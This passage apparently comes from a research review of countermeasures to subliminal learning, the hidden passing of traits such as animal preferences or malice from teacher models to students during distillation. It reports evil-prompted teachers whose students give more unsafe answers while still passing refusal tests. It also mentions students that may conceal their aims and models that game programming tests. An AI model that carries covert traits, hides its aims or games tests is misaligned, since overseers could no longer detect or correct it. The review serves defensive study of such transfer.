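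A penalty that rose from zero suppressed French just as well as an early penalty, so an early penalty was not necessary for suppression in this experiment. The early penalty did better on mathematics. The three schedules that ended at full strength left the student at 38 to 42 percent accuracy, perhaps because a strong penalty at the end pulls the student back towards the base model and removes some of the skill.

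Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried three simpler countermeasures on the reasoning data. Stopping training once the loss on held-out examples levelled off did not prevent the trait, because this usually happened near the end of the first pass, by which time the student had already acquired it. Freezing the early layers, which earlier work had linked to trait transfer, reduced the trait only partly, and the more layers they froze, the worse the student did at mathematics. Paraphrasing often left the trait in place, but they reworded only the instructions attached to each problem, not the teacher's solutions, so this result is weak evidence about whether rewriting the text that carries the trait would work.

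### Why other penalties made things worse

Penalties can also strengthen a trait, as Feng and colleagues found when they trained students of cat-loving teachers. They saw the same effect with a penalty much closer to Yanagisawa's when they trained students on answers selected to favour a trait. In that method, a coefficient controls how strongly the student is held to its starting model's probabilities. The trait did not transfer at all with a small coefficient, and larger coefficients made it stronger.

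The two groups asked different questions. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate with the most transfer, which shows how much of the trait a penalised student can acquire. Yanagisawa and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. At a fixed rate, a penalised student may just change less during training, and a higher rate might bring the trait back. Nobody has yet tested this by running liminal training at several learning rates, so the method's settings deserve as much attention as its average results.

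A penalty aimed at the trait itself costs less. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use a fixed set of test answers and measure how the base model's probabilities for them change when a prompt gives it the trait. This gives them a single number $c$ for how far a student has drifted towards the trait during training. They allow it to move freely within a narrow corridor and penalise it only outside:

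$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\, c - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}} - c)^2\right]$$

In one experiment, a prompt made a Qwen teacher malicious, and Qwen students trained on its number sequences. The students gave misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and 6.4 percent with the corridor, which didn't reduce their accuracy at continuing number sequences. Matching that result with an ordinary KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points, because the penalty limits every change, useful or not. In Llama students, the corridor lowered accuracy by around 4 points in the animal experiments, and preferences for most of the animals had barely transferred even with ordinary training.

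The corridor can't block a trait that nobody has thought of, because the developer must write a prompt for the trait before measuring drift towards it. Inoculation prompting has the same limitation, since it adds a request for the trait to the training examples so that the student doesn't learn to show it unasked. Liminal training doesn't require the developer to know the trait in advance, but it also doesn't show what it has blocked.

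### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to identify the trait from the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, is based on the observation that a teacher model with a preference for owls has that preference whether it is writing code or summarising the news, while the skills it uses differ from task to task. If several students start from the same base model and each trains on a different task from the same teacher, the weight changes they share should reflect the trait.

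Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights after training on task $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change over $m$ tasks, and

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top$$

a matrix that measures how much the changes vary in each direction. The average alone isn't good enough, because the students may all have learned a lot of skill and only a little of the trait. STIFLE therefore discounts the directions in which the students disagree:

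$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

Suppose only two directions matter, one for the trait and one for a skill. Three tasks move the student by 0.95, 1.10 and 0.95 along the trait direction and by 1, 3 and 5 along the skill direction. The averages are 1 and 3, so the average change points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.005 and about 2.67, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so applying $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. This gives 200 for the trait and 1.1 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost exactly along the trait direction.

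Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions. The trait must move every student in the same direction, and much more consistently than any skill does. Its strength must not rise or fall with the strength of any skill. And the tasks must be varied enough that what is specific to each one averages out.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, which included number sequences, code, reasoning, news summaries and lists of names or minerals. The strength of transfer varied a lot. After training on summaries from a whale-loving teacher, the student named the whale nearly every time, but a love of giraffes didn't transfer through summaries at all. For each task, Egan and colleagues computed $\hat u$ from the other nine and subtracted that direction from the student's weight change:

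$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the student is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ the whole component along $\hat u$ is removed. On every task with measurable performance, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference while leaving performance intact, even though the direction came from entirely different tasks.

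To find out what the trait is, a developer can raise $\alpha$ well above 1. At values of roughly 5 to 8, performance on the tasks had already collapsed, and the student began to mention the animal when asked about unrelated things, such as the capital of France. Values above 1 push the student past the point where the trait is removed, so if $\hat u$ represented a liking for owls, one might expect the student to avoid them. Instead it named the animal even when asked for its least favourite. Perhaps $\hat u$ has more to do with how readily the animal comes up than with whether the student likes it, or perhaps such large changes no longer have simple effects.

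The consistency assumption is also easier to satisfy in this experiment than in practice, because the teacher had the same system prompt for all ten tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that failure would be fairly harmless, since students would not reliably inherit a trait that transfers erratically. That seems too optimistic, because a teacher that cheats only on programming tests might affect one or two tasks out of ten, and a student that inherited the habit could still do damage whenever it wrote code. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors and other conditional traits to future work.

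Real teachers pose a less obvious problem because they have many constant tendencies. Honesty, politeness and a habit of brief answers also appear in everything a well-trained model writes. STIFLE returns the most consistent direction, which Egan and colleagues acknowledge may not be a trait at all. With several constant traits, it would presumably return a mixture, and removing that mixture might leave the student without some of its teacher's good habits.

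### Does repetition help?

A much simpler countermeasure is to train the student on fewer distinct examples, repeated more often. A good worked solution shows its method openly, so the student may need only a moderate number of them, whereas it has to pick up a hidden trait from faint biases across a great many examples. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that this approach reduced the transfer of a trait while keeping the gains in mathematics.

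Other work on text written by the teacher, including Feng and colleagues' tests with repeated number sequences, mostly agrees about the trait. Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training examples, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. The trait came through more strongly as the number of distinct examples rose, until the effect levelled off. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports that the effect grew from 3.17 points with 512 examples to 9.92 with 8,000 in one setting, but that more data made no difference in some others.

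Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 did.

The conflict most likely comes from the training signal. Tang and colleagues used on-policy logit distillation. If 300 texts have 100 positions each, sampled text gives the student 30,000 tokens, while the teacher's probabilities over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens give it 1.5 billion numbers. A student trained repeatedly on the same few sampled texts can memorise their random quirks. The teacher's probabilities don't contain this sampling noise, and each repetition pushes the student towards the same bias. In the on-policy method, the student also writes its own continuations, so the same opening can lead to different texts.

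No experiment has compared sampled text with logits while varying only the repetition, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, repetition is an easy precaution for developers who train on sampled text but almost useless for those who distil from logits.

Repetition also matters for how developers test their data. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, a small dataset often gave a misleading picture of the trait. If the teacher loved tigers, for example, the student might favour lions. Only 2 of 16 animals stood out clearly from the alternatives after 1,000 examples, compared with 14 after 40,000. For the same reason, a countermeasure that works on a small dataset may fail on a large one. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained on 7,500 number sequences or at most 1,024 solutions, far fewer than many developers would use.

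### Animals as stand-ins

Researchers have tested most of these countermeasures only on harmless traits, such as a preference for a particular animal. They choose such preferences because they are easy to create and measure. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to study misalignment, but they couldn't get it to pass reliably from teacher to student, so they couldn't test whether their countermeasures would suppress it.

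Harmful traits can pass in the same way, at least when they are crude. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to make a teacher evil, then trained students only on numbers it generated. Three language models classified 2.0 percent of a control student's answers as unsafe, compared with 10.7, 23.0 and 33.7 percent after training on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples. Five people who rated the answers without knowing which student wrote them got similar figures. Yet the students were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal when given a harmful request, so a standard refusal test would not have caught the change.

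In this respect, the experiments by Liu and colleagues with malicious students are the most relevant test of a countermeasure so far. Their results suggest that using a different base model for the student helps against misalignment as well as animal preferences. Students gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time when their teacher came from a different model family, compared with 45.2 percent for Qwen students of a Qwen teacher. But Llama students hardly picked up the trait even from a Llama teacher, so their low rates with other teachers are weak evidence that changing the base model helps.

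Even a model given an evil prompt is a poor stand-in for the suspect system Greenblatt had in mind. The students in these experiments name their favorite animal when asked, and the malicious ones are openly malicious. A student that inherited a tendency to conceal its aims might pass all of these tests.

The separation between skill and trait is also artificial, because a love of owls has no bearing on arithmetic and a method can remove one and keep the other. Dong and colleagues found that a teacher trained on GSM8K could improve its students' mathematics through number sequences alone, so some skill passes through the same hidden route as the traits, and a method that closed the route completely would lose that skill. The problem is harder for a model that learned to pass programming tests partly by gaming them. Its skill and its willingness to cheat came from the same training and may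 well vary together from task to task, whereas STIFLE assumes that they do not.
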